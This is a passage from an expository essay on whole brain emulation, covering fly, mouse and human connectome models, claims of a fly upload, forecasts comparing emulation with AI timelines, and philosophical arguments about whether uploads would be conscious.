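Here *n*ᵢⱼ is the number of synapses from *j* to *i* on the map, and *s*ⱼ is +1 if neuron *j* excites other cells and −1 if it inhibits them. Shiu's team took these signs from a machine-learning program that had predicted each cell's neurotransmitter from the microscope images. *W* is a single constant for the whole brain and the only number they had to fit. They chose it so that when the sugar-sensing neurons fired 100 times a second, the neuron MN9 fired at about 80% of its maximum rate. MN9 helps extend the proboscis, the tube a fly eats with.

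The team then switched on other neurons in the model, such as those that detect water, bitter tastes or movement of the antennae, and followed the activity through the brain. They compared the results with recordings from live flies. They also silenced or activated chosen neurons in live flies to see whether feeding and grooming changed as the model predicted. Of 164 predictions, 91% were correct. Troitsky Variant reports that the figure is 84% if the tests that used light to activate neurons are excluded.

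These results are the best evidence so far that a wiring diagram can explain part of what a brain does. With only one adjustable number, the team had little room to tune the model to give the right answers. But the predictions concern two fairly simple behaviours, feeding and grooming, and the team had already used the feeding circuit to set *W*. The model also leaves out gap junctions and most effects of neuromodulators, and it cannot learn. Its neurons stay silent until someone stimulates them, whereas a living brain is always active.

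Flies may also be unusually good subjects for emulation. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) points out that wiring is very similar from fly to fly and largely determines what the circuits do, while much of what a mammal's cortex does is learned. A method that works for a fly's taste reflexes could therefore fail for a person's knowledge of law.

On a generous reading, Shiu's model meets the minimum standard for an emulation of a fly's brain, though it is a crude one. It includes about 127,400 neurons, or 91% of those on the map, which meets the full report's threshold but not the web edition's. It separates cells that excite from cells that inhibit but otherwise treats every neuron alike, so it barely satisfies the requirement for different cell types.

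Lappalainen and colleagues dealt differently with the numbers a connectome leaves out. They modelled about 45,000 neurons of the fly's visual system and kept the measured pattern of connections fixed. They then trained the remaining settings, such as how quickly each type of cell responds, until the network could detect movement in film clips. The training used no recordings from flies, but the model matched neural activity from about 25 earlier studies. It did much worse when the researchers altered the wiring or the signs of the synapses. So training doesn't disqualify a model if the measured wiring constrains it and it is then tested on data not used in training.

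### Did Eon Systems upload a fly?

On 7 March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems published a video of a virtual fly that walks, cleans its head with its front legs, turns towards a smell and eats. The next day the company announced that it had uploaded a fruit fly. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported the company's claim that the model covered more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses.

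Eon had assembled the fly from existing parts. The wiring came from FlyWire and the brain model from Shiu, who now works for Eon. Lappalainen's model supplied vision. The body was NeuroMechFly, a free virtual fly with realistic joints, and the physics program MuJoCo calculated its movements. Eon's contribution was to connect these parts in a loop, so that the virtual world stimulates the senses, the brain model responds, and the body moves, which changes what the senses receive. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) credits the earlier researchers and calls the fly "very much a work-in-progress".

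The main problem is that the FlyWire map covers only the brain. The circuits that control a fly's legs are in the nerve cord, its equivalent of a spinal cord. The brain's wiring could at most supply a command to walk or groom, and something else had to coordinate the six legs. Troitsky Variant explains that Eon's engineers designed, and partly trained, the link between neuron firing and joint movement. Nobody has measured that link in a real fly.

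The measured wiring therefore explains some behaviours in the video better than others. The evidence is strongest for feeding, because Shiu's team had already traced the path from sugar-sensing neurons to MN9 and checked it in live flies. The wiring can plausibly explain why the fly starts grooming, but not how its legs move. The walking gait depends on the added machinery.

The blog post *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* asked how the brain model could control a body without a modelled nerve cord, and whether the model showed known signs of working memory. In a real fly, for instance, a patch of activity moves around a ring of neurons as the fly turns, tracking which way it is facing. A video of the simulated fly walking cannot show whether the model has similar activity.

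Some coverage made the claim sound more precise than it was. Futurism wrote that the underlying model predicted behaviour with 95% accuracy. According to Troitsky Variant, that number appears in Eon's announcements but not in Shiu's paper, which gives 91%. The 91% describes predictions about feeding and grooming circuits in a model without a body. It doesn't measure how closely Eon's fly resembles a real one. By autumn 2026 Eon had still not published a peer-reviewed paper on the combined system. Shiu also helped write the 2025 report that defines the minimum standard, and the report discloses that he owns shares in Eon.

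Less than three weeks after the video, Bingni Brunton's group at the University of Washington released a preprint that showed how little a realistic walk proves. They connected a worm's connectome to the virtual fly body through a small network trained to reproduce the gait of real flies. The hybrid, which they called a digital sphinx, walked convincingly, with six coordinated legs and rhythmic activity in its "neurons". It makes no biological sense, since a fly uses more motor neurons for its legs than a worm has neurons in its whole body. The group proposed that a model shouldn't count as an emulation unless its parts keep their biological meaning.

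Some lifelike virtual flies contain no fly wiring. Janelia's *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life* describes one that walks, flies and steers by sight. Its controller is an artificial neural network that learned to copy the recorded movements of real flies. The sphinx and the Janelia fly show that watching Eon's fly move is a poor way to tell whether its brain model contributes anything.

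### Nerve cords and video games

Two connectomes published in 2026 cover the nerve cord as well as the brain. The first, published in June by a Harvard and Princeton team, has around 160,000 neurons. According to the team's release, carried by Business News This Week as *Researchers Publish First Complete Connectome of Fruit Fly Brain and 'Spinal Cord'*, many of the fly's behaviours are controlled by local circuits for each body part, not by a central hub in the brain. This makes the missing nerve cord in Eon's model look even more serious.

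The connectome of a male fly followed on 3 September. MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026) presents it as the first chance to compare male and female brains synapse by synapse. The official release's figure of 166,700 neurons, reprinted in WebWire's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience*, is safer to use than the figure of about 150,000 in The New Indian Express' *Scientists map 300 million connections in fruit fly brain*. Counts of the connections range from about 125 million to more than 300 million, possibly because counting methods differ.

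Mineault calls the nerve cord a potential game changer because modellers can now follow signals from the brain to the neurons that drive the muscles. The first results to attract wide attention involved video games. *Google Mapped A Fruit Fly Brain* (Leong, 2026) describes how the software engineer Alex Wormuth connected the male fly's wiring to the 1993 shooting game *Doom*. He fed each frame into the model's sensory neurons and used the resulting activity to control the player. When the player took damage, the program stimulated two dopamine-releasing cells as a training signal. Another programmer used the connectome to control Mario, but the character often ran into walls.

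These demonstrations do less to validate the map's practical usefulness than Leong thinks. Mineault looked at the source code he could find and concluded that most of the projects don't show a full loop from sensation to movement. The fly that plays the rhythm game *Beat Saber* was trained heavily on one song, makes little use of what it sees and cannot play other songs. Some programmers added to the connectome a flexible trained controller that could have learned the game by itself. Others changed the connectome's own settings through training. Mineault likes the projects as a way to interest people in neuroscience, but he says getting an intact connectome to sense and act is still a research problem.

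A good test is whether the model can predict something its builders didn't already know, such as how a fly responds to a new stimulus or which abilities it loses when a particular neuron is silenced. Shiu's team ran tests like this for feeding and grooming. Nobody has done so for a fly's whole range of behaviour, which includes courtship songs, fighting and remembering an unpleasant smell.

An upload would also have to reproduce the traits of a particular individual. Even flies with identical genes can differ in their habits, such as a preference for turning left or right that persists for days. Researchers could measure a fly's habits, scan its brain and check whether a model built from the scan shows the same ones. None of the fly models described here attempts this. Zanichelli and colleagues say researchers still need to record a fly's brain activity and then map its wiring.

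### The mouse

The largest finished mouse project covers a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about the size of a grain of sand. The MICrONS consortium first recorded about 75,000 neurons there while the mouse watched videos, in 14 sessions of 80 minutes each. It then sliced and imaged the same tissue, which contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. By January 2025 people had proofread only about 1,700 axons, so much of the wiring map was still unchecked software output.

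Models of the mouse brain mostly predate this map. The Allen Institute describes one with 230,000 neurons in a column of visual cortex. Its builders estimated the connections from several kinds of experiment and adjusted them until the neurons fired at realistic rates. They also showed the model moving stripes and compared its response with recordings from real mice. A later study found that the pattern of electrical currents in the model was wrong, and improved it by changing the connection strengths and adding feedback from other brain areas. A model can therefore produce realistic firing rates even when the mechanism behind them is wrong.

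The Blue Brain Project, which began in 2005, used estimated wiring to go further, modelling 4.2 million neurons of rat cortex in great detail. Its researchers placed neurons of realistic shapes in a virtual block of tissue, connected them where their branches came close together, and removed connections until the density looked right. The neuroscientist Yves Frégnac objected that such wiring is only statistically realistic. Even a perfect model built this way would not reproduce any particular rat's brain, so the method could lead to a generic emulation but never to an upload.

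Wang and colleagues took the opposite approach, modeling neural activity without using the wiring. They trained a neural network on 900 minutes of recordings from mouse visual cortex, and it could predict how individual neurons would respond to new videos. They could adapt it to new mice by retraining only part of the network. It may be very useful for planning experiments, but it is a simulation rather than an emulation, because its internal connections aren't the mouse's.

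The next mapping projects aim for ten cubic millimetres, about 2 to 3% of the mouse brain. The US National Institutes of Health committed $150 million to this kind of work in 2023, though cuts in early 2025 seem to have affected a large Harvard-led project, which is continuing without the agency's support. Schons thinks that expansion microscopy, protein barcodes and Google's PATHFINDER software have made it possible to map a whole mouse brain in about five years for $100 million. Nobody has yet combined the three at near that scale. Proofreading with PATHFINDER alone would probably cost more than $100 million, so his estimate depends on the barcodes removing most of the remaining human work.

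Even with a complete map, modellers would have no single-cell recordings from most of the brain. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore see the mouse as the critical test of whether researchers can infer what neurons do from their structure and chemistry, which a human upload would require.

### The human brain

The largest piece of human brain mapped at this level of detail is a cubic millimetre of temporal cortex. It contains about 16,000 neurons, and people had fully proofread only 104 of them when the 2025 report appeared. So no model of a whole human brain can use measured wiring, whatever computer it runs on.

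Fudan University's 2024 simulation had as many neurons as a human brain, but Schons reports that each neuron had only 600 synapses on average, between a fifth and a tenth of the real number. The researchers simulated about five minutes of brain activity at 1/120th of normal speed, which would have taken about ten hours. They based the wiring on an MRI scan of one researcher's brain, but the scan was far too coarse to make the model an upload of that person.

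## Would uploads arrive before human-level AI built in other ways?

Uploads would probably not arrive first. The most optimistic detailed forecast puts the first emulation of a human brain in the late 2040s, and that would be a generic emulation, not an upload. A fairly sceptical panel of experts expects human-level AI at about the same time, and other forecasters expect it far sooner. Uploads could still come first if AI progress stopped for several decades while brain research continued.

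Hanson's argument depends heavily on whether uploads arrive first. If AI can already do skilled work more cheaply than any person, employers have little reason to pay for copies of a skilled person.

### Hanson's premise

In 1994 Hanson imagined that computers would reach roughly the processing power of the human brain before anyone could write human-level software for them, because designing intelligence from scratch would turn out to be one of the hardest design problems. Neuroscientists would then learn to model small brain units well enough for engineers to port a brain to a computer before anyone had designed a mind.

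In Hanson's scenario, computers can beat people at many specific tasks, and people with machine help can be many times more productive than people without it. But human labour must remain important enough that losing a substantial fraction of it would reduce economic output by a substantial fraction. The scenario therefore requires uploads to arrive before AI can replace most skilled workers, whether or not that AI is called "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, meaning roughly AI that matches people at nearly all mental work).

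The hardware part of the premise has held up well. Hanson's illustrative figure for running a brain was 10¹⁵ instructions a second, and about 15 H100 chips can do that much arithmetic. Even if an emulation needs 10,000 to 40,000 chips, researchers at Fudan University already had 14,000 for their simulation, but they didn't have a brain scan good enough to run on them.

Hanson's claim about AI has held up much less well. He contrasted designing a mind with porting an existing one, but the developers of today's leading AI models do neither. They train large neural networks on text and practice problems, which produces programs they only partly understand. So human-level AI could arrive before uploads even if designing intelligence is as hard as Hanson thought.

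In a later talk named after his book *The Age of Em*, Hanson said he had asked AI researchers with at least 20 years' experience what percentage of the distance to human-level abilities their field had covered in that time. They typically told him 5 to 10%, with no noticeable acceleration. At that pace, human-level AI would take two to four centuries, while he thought emulation would take roughly one century even in the worst case. In a blog post quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, he expected the world economy's next great jump in growth "sometime in the next few centuries".

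This evidence was weak even then. Hanson didn't say how many researchers he had asked, and nobody knows how to measure progress as a percentage of the distance to human intelligence. The calculation also assumed that progress would continue at the same speed, but it hasn't.

### When might someone emulate a human brain?

Anders Sandberg, co-author of the 2008 roadmap, tried to answer this with a statistical model. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, assumed that emulation would arrive as soon as a project had enough affordable computing power, a way to scan a whole brain, and enough neuroscience to turn the scan into a working model. The arrival date is therefore the latest of three dates:

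*T* = max(*T*ₕ, *T*ₛ, *T*ₙ)

where *h* stands for hardware, *s* for scanning and *n* for neuroscience. Sandberg didn't know any of these dates, so he gave each a range of plausible values and had a computer pick from the ranges 100,000 times. The hardware date depended on how much detail an emulation needs, how fast computing gets cheaper, and a budget of between $1 million and $1 billion.

Half of the successful runs reached emulation before 2064, and the middle half fell between 2053 and 2080. The chance of success before 2040 was 2.4%. These figures all assume that emulation is possible.

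The dates are sensitive to the assumed price of computing. In *Computing Cost Floor Soon*, Hanson complained that an earlier version of Sandberg's model assumed prices would soon stop falling. Sandberg's revised paper includes a version in which prices keep falling, but its median date is 2115, half a century later. That version's curve follows the slow long-run trend in computing and misses the faster progress after 2000. Sandberg said his model mostly combined his own guesses.

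Hardware arrived last in 56% of Sandberg's runs, but it now looks like a smaller obstacle. In a 2026 memo, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, forum user djbinder estimates that renting the 20,000 H100s needed for one emulation would cost about $40,000 an hour. This comes to $350 million a year, well within Sandberg's range of budgets. If the estimate is roughly right, the date of the first emulation now depends on scanning and neuroscience. Sandberg warned that if neuroscience is the last requirement to be met, success may come suddenly, after a long period in which the field seems to make no progress.

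In a newer forecast from 2026, Schons thinks researchers could build an accurate emulation of a fly or a fish larva in three to eight years. If they succeed, he expects a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He calls these numbers optimistic. The costs could easily be ten times as high, and he allows another ten years for the mouse and another 20 to 50 for the human, which might push the human emulation into the 2090s.

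His budget for the human brain seems low even by his own figures, since he estimates that the first human wiring diagram alone would cost about $100 billion. That estimate is based on today's prices for microscopes and data storage, so he presumably expects those prices to fall.

Schons also expects the first human emulation to be generic, because modellers will have to pool data from many brains. He regards copying a particular person as a further, more speculative step, and gives no date for it. Hanson's copyable lawyer would therefore arrive later than the late 2040s even if Schons's forecast proved correct.

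### What neuroscientists think

Neuroscientists in general seem to be more pessimistic than Schons. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, surveyed 312 of them between August and October 2024. They set a strict standard for an emulation, that nobody could tell it from the original brain by its behaviour. They then asked for the years by which respondents were 10%, 50% and 90% confident that one would exist for each of three species. These were the median answers:

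| Species | 10% confident | 50% confident | 90% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

The median neuroscientist surveyed doesn't expect even a 300-neuron worm to be emulated until about 2045, by which time Schons hopes to have emulated a mouse brain. A strict definition of emulation in the survey may explain part of this gap. The survey's date for human emulation is also approximate, because after 2095 respondents could choose only 2125, 2150, 2200 or "never".

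The survey has other weaknesses. Only 7.3% of the invited attendees of a computational neuroscience conference and 12.1% of the invited memory specialists replied. Its three authors also have an interest in the subject. Kendziorra works for the European Biostasis Foundation, and *How likely is brain preservation to work*, a post by one of the three, explains that they wanted expert opinion on whether preserving brains could work. That interest would presumably favour early dates, but the respondents didn't give them.

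Respondents also disagreed about whether anyone could recover memories from a scan of a dead brain. Although 70.5% agreed that long-term memories lie mainly in the wiring and the strengths of synapses, only 45.6% agreed that anyone could, even in principle, read a specific memory from a static snapshot of a brain that included its molecules, and 32.1% disagreed. Many thought that reading a memory would also require recordings of the brain's activity or information about what the animal had experienced.

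Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues then asked the neuroscientists about a brain preserved under ideal conditions. The median respondent gave a 40% chance that such a brain could in theory yield an emulation with the original's memories if modellers had activity recordings only from other members of the species. If they had also recorded from the same brain before death, the median rose to 62%. On an easier question, whether anyone could decode at least some memories from the preserved brain, the median was 41%, but answers clustered around 10% and 75%, so many respondents thought it very unlikely and many others thought it would probably work.

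An experiment could do more than another survey to settle this. In December 2025, the *Brain Inspired* podcast episode *BI 227 Decoding Memories* discussed a prize for reading one non-trivial memory from a map of an animal's synapses. A winning entry would be strong evidence for the optimists, though reading one memory is much easier than emulating the animal.

### How close is human-level AI?

AI has been advancing much faster than brain emulation. The research organisation METR measures AI progress by a model's "time horizon", the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes successfully half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the horizon of GPT-4, released in March 2023, at 3.5 minutes. By May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* listed a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.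 METR says its current tasks can't reliably measure longer horizons.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects this to continue for some time. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) puts the doubling time at four to four and a half months. At that rate, the horizon would grow from 16 hours to 2,000 hours, about a working year, before the end of 2028.

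There are good reasons not to take this extrapolation literally. A worker who fails half the time needs a lot of supervision, and METR's tasks lean towards software, where results are often easy to check. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* is about this kind of work (SWE is software engineering). Its author had expected AI progress to be slower in 2026 than in 2025, but now expects it to be a good deal faster.

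Expert opinion on AI can change within months. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) recalls recording a video on why many experts had come to expect AGI later, but opinion swung back before he published it. The programmer Andrej Karpathy dismissed AI agents as "slop" in October 2025 and called them "alien tools" two months later.

The slowest prominent forecast comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly surveys a panel of experts. According to its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert puts AGI at 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100. The panel counts AI as AGI only if it outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, and AI could threaten most skilled jobs well before then. The institute also said in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the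 Future of AI Research* (2026) that its median expert seems to be substantially underestimating progress.

Even the panel's late date leaves little time for uploads to arrive first. Schons's most optimistic date for even a generic human emulation is only slightly earlier than 2050. If the panel and the median neuroscientist are both right, human-level AI will arrive 75 years before uploads.

### What could let emulation catch up?

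AI progress might stall, which would also slow emulation, because researchers now rely on neural networks to trace neurons. In The Transmitter's *Special Report 2025* (2025), AI and deep learning featured prominently among the new tools that neuroscientists named as the most transformative in their field. But the existing software would still work, and a stall that lasted until 2080 would give emulation a real chance. The stall would have to begin soon, before AI had replaced the workers Hanson wants to copy.

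Governments might also stop AI development deliberately. djbinder considers a global moratorium the best case for emulation, but guesses there is only a 10% chance that world politics would permit a moratorium, even assuming emulations would be useful. How long it would need to last depends on when it began. A few years might be enough if researchers already had AGI-level tools and could keep using them, but an earlier moratorium would have to last for decades.

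A sharp rise in funding would help, because the field is tiny. Fewer than 500 people in the world work specifically on brain emulation, and djbinder puts spending on it in the low tens of millions of dollars a year. A billion dollars would be many times that, but new laboratories take years to build and staff, so djbinder expects almost no benefit if AGI is less than five years away. Spending on the scale of the AI industry, hundreds of billions of dollars, could bring emulation forward considerably, but nobody seems likely to spend that much before AGI arrives.

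### How soon could uploads follow AGI?

If AI arrives first, it may speed up work on emulation. Schons is sceptical that the effect would be dramatic, because the main delays come from handling tissue and much of the skill takes years of laboratory practice to acquire. djbinder agrees that handling tissue limits the pace, but thinks that very capable AI could remove nearly every other delay.

djbinder estimates that if AGI arrived tomorrow, tracing neurons and correcting the wiring map would become almost free. Researchers would still need 3 to 12 months to work out the rules by which neurons respond and learn, because neurons grown in a laboratory take one to three months to mature and the work needs at least two batches. Scanning a mouse, emulating it and comparing its behaviour with a real mouse's would then take two to four months, and preparing and scanning the human brain would take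 another two to four.

The total is about six months if everything works the first time and someone spends around $10 billion on equipment. djbinder thinks more than a year is more realistic. The memo's summary gives "several years", but its list of steps implies less time, so "about a year or more" better reflects the estimate.

More microscopes would speed up the scans, but extra machines wouldn't make neurons mature sooner or shorten the several weeks it takes to prepare a brain chemically. Teams also have good reason to practise on mice first, because if they discover after a destructive scan that they failed to label an important protein, they can't scan that brain again.

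A better scanner might avoid some of this, but djbinder doubts that even a superintelligent AI could find one, because any scanner would have to extract petabytes of detail from more than a litre of tissue. djbinder admits to not having looked very hard for alternatives.

If anything, a year seems too short for an upload that has to hold down a job. Researchers have to wait six months to find out whether an emulated mouse learns over that time as a real mouse does, because the real mouse can't be sped up. A cautious team might also want to test the method on monkeys. The memo's figures are rough, since djbinder relied heavily on the AI model Claude for the calculations.

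The first uploads would also be too expensive for most work. djbinder's figures imply that an hour of an upload's work would cost at least $8,000 if it ran at five times human speed, and $40,000 at normal speed. A senior professional costs about $200 an hour. If computing prices halved every two years, uploads would take another 11 to 15 years to match that, and AI would also be getting cheaper during that time.

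## Can the consequences be studied without settling whether uploads are conscious?

Most economic questions about uploads can be studied without settling whether they are conscious. Wages, output and population depend on what uploads do, and a successful upload does what the original person would have done, whether or not it feels anything. Consciousness matters much more to whether a world full of uploads would be a good one. People's beliefs about it would also affect how many volunteered for uploading and what rights they gave to uploads.

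Philosophers use "qualia" for the felt qualities of experience, such as the painfulness of a headache or the way red looks. A computer can print "my head hurts", but philosophers disagree about whether anything in a computer could feel pain.

### The argument from behaviour

The case for studying the economics separately has five steps:

1. Uploading is feasible only if an upload responds to the world as the original person would have.
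2. Employers, lenders and rivals react to behaviour. An employer wants a correct contract, a lender wants the money back, and a lawyer loses clients to anyone who does the same work for less.
3. An upload's own decisions, such as whether to take a job or agree to be copied, are also behaviour.
4. Output, wages and population result from these reactions and decisions.
5. So if uploads are feasible, they will affect output, wages and population in the same way whether or not they have qualia.

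Hanson relied on the first step in 1994. He accepted that some people would doubt that an upload felt anything, but argued that "it must act just as if it feels" because it must act like the original brain. In one of his examples, a lawyer agrees to be copied if she thinks the copy's life would be worth living. To predict the number of copies, an economist only needs to know whether she agrees.

Sandberg and Bostrom make the same distinction. They say that an emulation able to do a human job doesn't seem to depend on any strong metaphysical assumption, but that a conscious emulation does, because it requires that the same mental state can occur in physically different things.

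### What if feelings affect behaviour?

The first step is the easiest to dispute. People go to the dentist because their teeth hurt. If pain causes the visit, and a computer cannot feel pain, then a computer model of a brain lacks one of the causes of human behaviour. It might neglect its injuries or have no motive to work.

In that case the emulation would fail, and anyone who employed it would notice. The failure would show that uploads were not feasible, without showing that Hanson was wrong about what would happen if they were.

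Alternatively, qualia may accompany brain activity without affecting what people do. Emulations without qualia would then behave the same as emulations with them, so employers and lenders could not detect the difference, and the economics would be the same.

It is also possible that qualia affect behaviour in people, while something unfelt has the same effects in a computer. For example, an upload could pull back its hand in response to a damage signal without feeling pain. It would still behave normally, so the economics would again be the same. Whichever view of qualia is right, the economist only needs to know whether the computer reproduces any effects qualia have on behaviour.

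The same reasoning applies to claims that the brain does something no computer can. The physicist Roger Penrose suggested that quantum gravity is important in the brain, which Hanson thought extremely unlikely. Sandberg and Bostrom assume that a computer can calculate everything the brain does, or at least everything that affects behaviour. They add that trying to build emulations would be a way to test this assumption. If it is false, there will be no uploads and so no upload economy.

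### How similar must the behaviour be?

An upload needn't repeat its original's exact words, but it has to keep behaving like the original over time. A copy that did well in an interview but lost all interest in its work a month later would be a poor employee.

The most demanding test that Sandberg and Bostrom describe is whether people who know the original can tell the upload's answers from the original's. An upload could fail this test and still be a good lawyer. However, Hanson expects uploads not only to work but also to borrow money, repay it and decide whether to make more copies. An upload that drafted contracts perfectly but never wanted anything for itself could replace lawyers, though its numbers would grow only if somebody else chose to copy it. Anyone making a prediction about uploads therefore has to say which kinds of behaviour it relies on.

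Emulation could also succeed for some jobs and fail for others. If uploads could practice law competently but could not nurse patients, Hanson's argument would apply to lawyers' wages but not to nurses'.

The second step also needs a qualification, because customers sometimes care about more than behaviour. A patient might want a therapist who really feels sympathy, even if an upload would say all the same things. Such patients would pay more for a human therapist if they believed that uploads felt nothing, whether or not they were right. Few clients seem likely to pay more for a human contract lawyer for this reason.

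### Where consciousness matters

Hanson argued that lower wages needn't be bad for uploads, because by agreeing to be copied they would show that they preferred many poorer copies to one richer one, much as parents accept the expense of children. This defence assumes that uploads' lives can go well or badly. If uploads feel nothing, it is hard to see how anything could be good or bad for them, and the outcome should probably be judged by its effects on biological people.

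If uploads are conscious, their lives could easily count for more in total welfare than everyone else's. With a thousand uploads for every biological person, a small loss to each upload would outweigh a gain 900 times as large to each biological person, if equal gains and losses count equally. Economists can predict how many uploads there will be and what they will earn without knowing whether uploads are conscious, but they need to know that to judge whether the result is an improvement.

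People deciding whether to be uploaded would also care about consciousness. In *Mind Uploading*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2014) writes that if all that remained of him were an upload with no capacity for consciousness, he arguably would not exist. He thinks uploads would probably be conscious, but he would still hesitate before a procedure that destroyed his brain, because he isn't sure the upload would be him.

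People would decide whether to be uploaded based on what they believed about uploads' consciousness, even if they were wrong. Few healthy people would volunteer if they thought uploads felt nothing. Many might volunteer if they thought uploads were conscious, and if that belief were false, nothing the uploads said afterwards would reveal the mistake.

Widespread doubt that uploads are conscious would probably delay Hanson's economy more than prevent it, since a few volunteers could be copied many times. He thought many of the first uploads might be cryonics patients, people whose bodies or brains were frozen after death in the hope of revival and who have less to lose than the living.

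Voters and courts would also act on their beliefs about whether uploads are conscious. Hanson expected many people to believe that uploads had feelings, because uploads would behave as if they did. Chalmers predicts that gradual uploading would persuade most people that uploads are conscious. They would meet friends and relatives who had artificial parts in their brains and behaved normally, and few would seriously think that these people had lost consciousness.

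Neither prediction is based on survey evidence, and Chalmers's depends on gradual replacement, which engineers may never attempt. If they scan dead brains instead, relatives will attend a funeral and later meet a program that claims to be the dead person. They might find this much less persuasive than gradual replacement.

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the philosopher John Searle agreed that people would be unable to resist crediting a robot with mental states if it behaved like a human and they knew nothing more about it. But he thought they would change their minds on learning that it was only following a program, which voters would know about uploads from the start.

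Experts might not be much help to a court. *AI and Consciousness* reports that the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said in 2025 that AI systems were already conscious. In 2026, Anil Seth, Ned Block and Giulio Tononi published a *Nature* article called "Three reasons why AI is not conscious and perhaps never will be", which is cited in *Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)* (2026). These claims concern AI rather than uploads, but both sides in a case about uploads could probably find distinguished experts to support them.

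The table sorts eight questions by whether they need an answer about qualia.

| Question | Does it need an answer about qualia? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Could an upload do a lawyer's job? | No | Clients can judge the work |
| How far would wages fall if the law allowed free copying? | No | Wages depend on the supply of workers and what they produce |
| How fast would the upload population grow? | No | It depends on costs and on decisions to make copies |
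| Would some customers pay extra for a human? | Only about people's beliefs | Customers act on what they think uploads feel |
| Would people volunteer for uploading? | Only about people's beliefs | Volunteers cannot check beforehand |
| Would voters and courts grant uploads rights? | Only about people's beliefs | A false belief has the same effect on a vote as a true one |
| Would someone who uploads feel anything afterwards? | Yes | This is a question about qualia |
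| Would a world of many poor uploads be a good one? | Yes | The answer depends on whether the uploads' lives count |

### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

Chalmers has the best-known argument that uploads would be conscious. He thinks consciousness depends on how a system's parts affect one another, whatever they are made of. In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995), he describes this organisation by listing the parts, the states each part can be in, and the rules by which each part's next state depends on the other parts and on inputs. An accurate emulation would copy this organisation.

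Chalmers asks the reader to suppose that a silicon copy of his brain, with exactly the same organisation, feels nothing. Surgeons could then turn him into that copy gradually, replacing one neuron at a time with a chip that responds to every input as the neuron did. His behaviour would never change. But he would start with rich experiences and end with none, so they would have to either vanish suddenly or fade along the way.

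If consciousness disappeared suddenly, a single neuron, or even a few molecules inside it, could switch all experience on and off. Chalmers finds this very implausible because no known law of nature has such a jump.

Chalmers argues against fading by imagining Joe, a man whose brain has been half replaced with silicon, at a basketball game. Joe says the players' uniforms are bright red and yellow, but he experiences only a tepid pink. He complains of a throbbing headache when he has only the mildest twinge. Joe is awake and rational, yet he is wrong about nearly everything he feels and has no way of finding out. Chalmers thinks it much more likely that Joe's experiences never faded, and that the silicon copy is conscious too.

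This doesn't show that the copy has the same experiences, because it might see blue where Chalmers sees red. His reply is a second thought experiment, "dancing qualia". If the experience changes from red to blue as the brain is replaced in ten equal steps, at least one step must make a noticeable difference. Surgeons could install the chips for that step beside the original neurons and add a switch. Flipping it back and forth would make an apple alternate between looking red and looking blue, but the person would notice nothing, because the rest of the brain would receive the same signals. Chalmers concludes that the colours would not change.

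Searle imagined the replacement differently in a 1992 passage that Chalmers quotes. As chips replace a patient's neurons, he starts to go blind. He wants to cry out that he can't see, but he hears his own voice calmly reporting a red object. Chalmers answers that the remaining neurons fire exactly as they would have without the chips, so nothing in them could correspond to a new belief that he is going blind.

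This seems a good answer to Searle, but the argument depends on trusting what people say about their own experience. Someone who doubts that chips can support experience has little reason to trust Joe, since his chips would make him say the same things whatever he felt. Chalmers admits that if surgeons performed the switching experiment, everyone would know in advance what the patient would say. He calls his reasoning a plausibility argument rather than a proof, and accepts that an opponent can reject it by saying that Joe is mistaken.

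The argument also applies only to exact functional copies. Mogensen, in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, points out that Chalmers's principle is consistent with the laws of nature allowing only neurons and similar cells to have the right organisation, in which case no silicon copy would be possible. A cheap upload might also leave out many details that don't affect its work. It could still do the jobs Hanson describes, but Chalmers's argument wouldn't show that it was conscious.

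### Simulated rain

Searle's 1980 article is mainly about understanding, though he says the same reasoning applies to pain and love. He imagines a man who knows no Chinese but operates a system of water pipes by following instructions in English. Each connection corresponds to a synapse in a Chinese speaker's brain. When the man receives a question in Chinese, he looks up which valves to turn, and the correct answer comes out at the other end. Searle says that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. If someone replies that the man and the pipes understand it together, Searle answers that the man could memorise the system and do all the work in his head without understanding any Chinese.

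Searle argues that copying the pattern of a brain's activity doesn't copy its power to produce a mind, just as simulating a rainstorm on a computer doesn't make anyone wet. The brain model he discusses reproduces the firing at every synapse, so Sandberg and Bostrom would probably call it an emulation, but calling it that doesn't answer his objection.

Chalmers replies that although a simulated rainstorm isn't wet, a simulated computer really is a computer. Some properties depend on material and others on organisation. The rainstorm example therefore can't show which kind of property consciousness is, and Chalmers needs his replacement argument to show that consciousness depends on organisation.

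The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland offered another reply. Shaking a magnet in a dark room produces no visible light, but light is still electromagnetic. In the same way, failing to see understanding in a room full of Chinese symbols may prove very little. Searle (1990), in *Is the brain's mind a computer program?*, answered that electromagnetic waves have physical effects, whereas a program's symbols can only bring about the next step.

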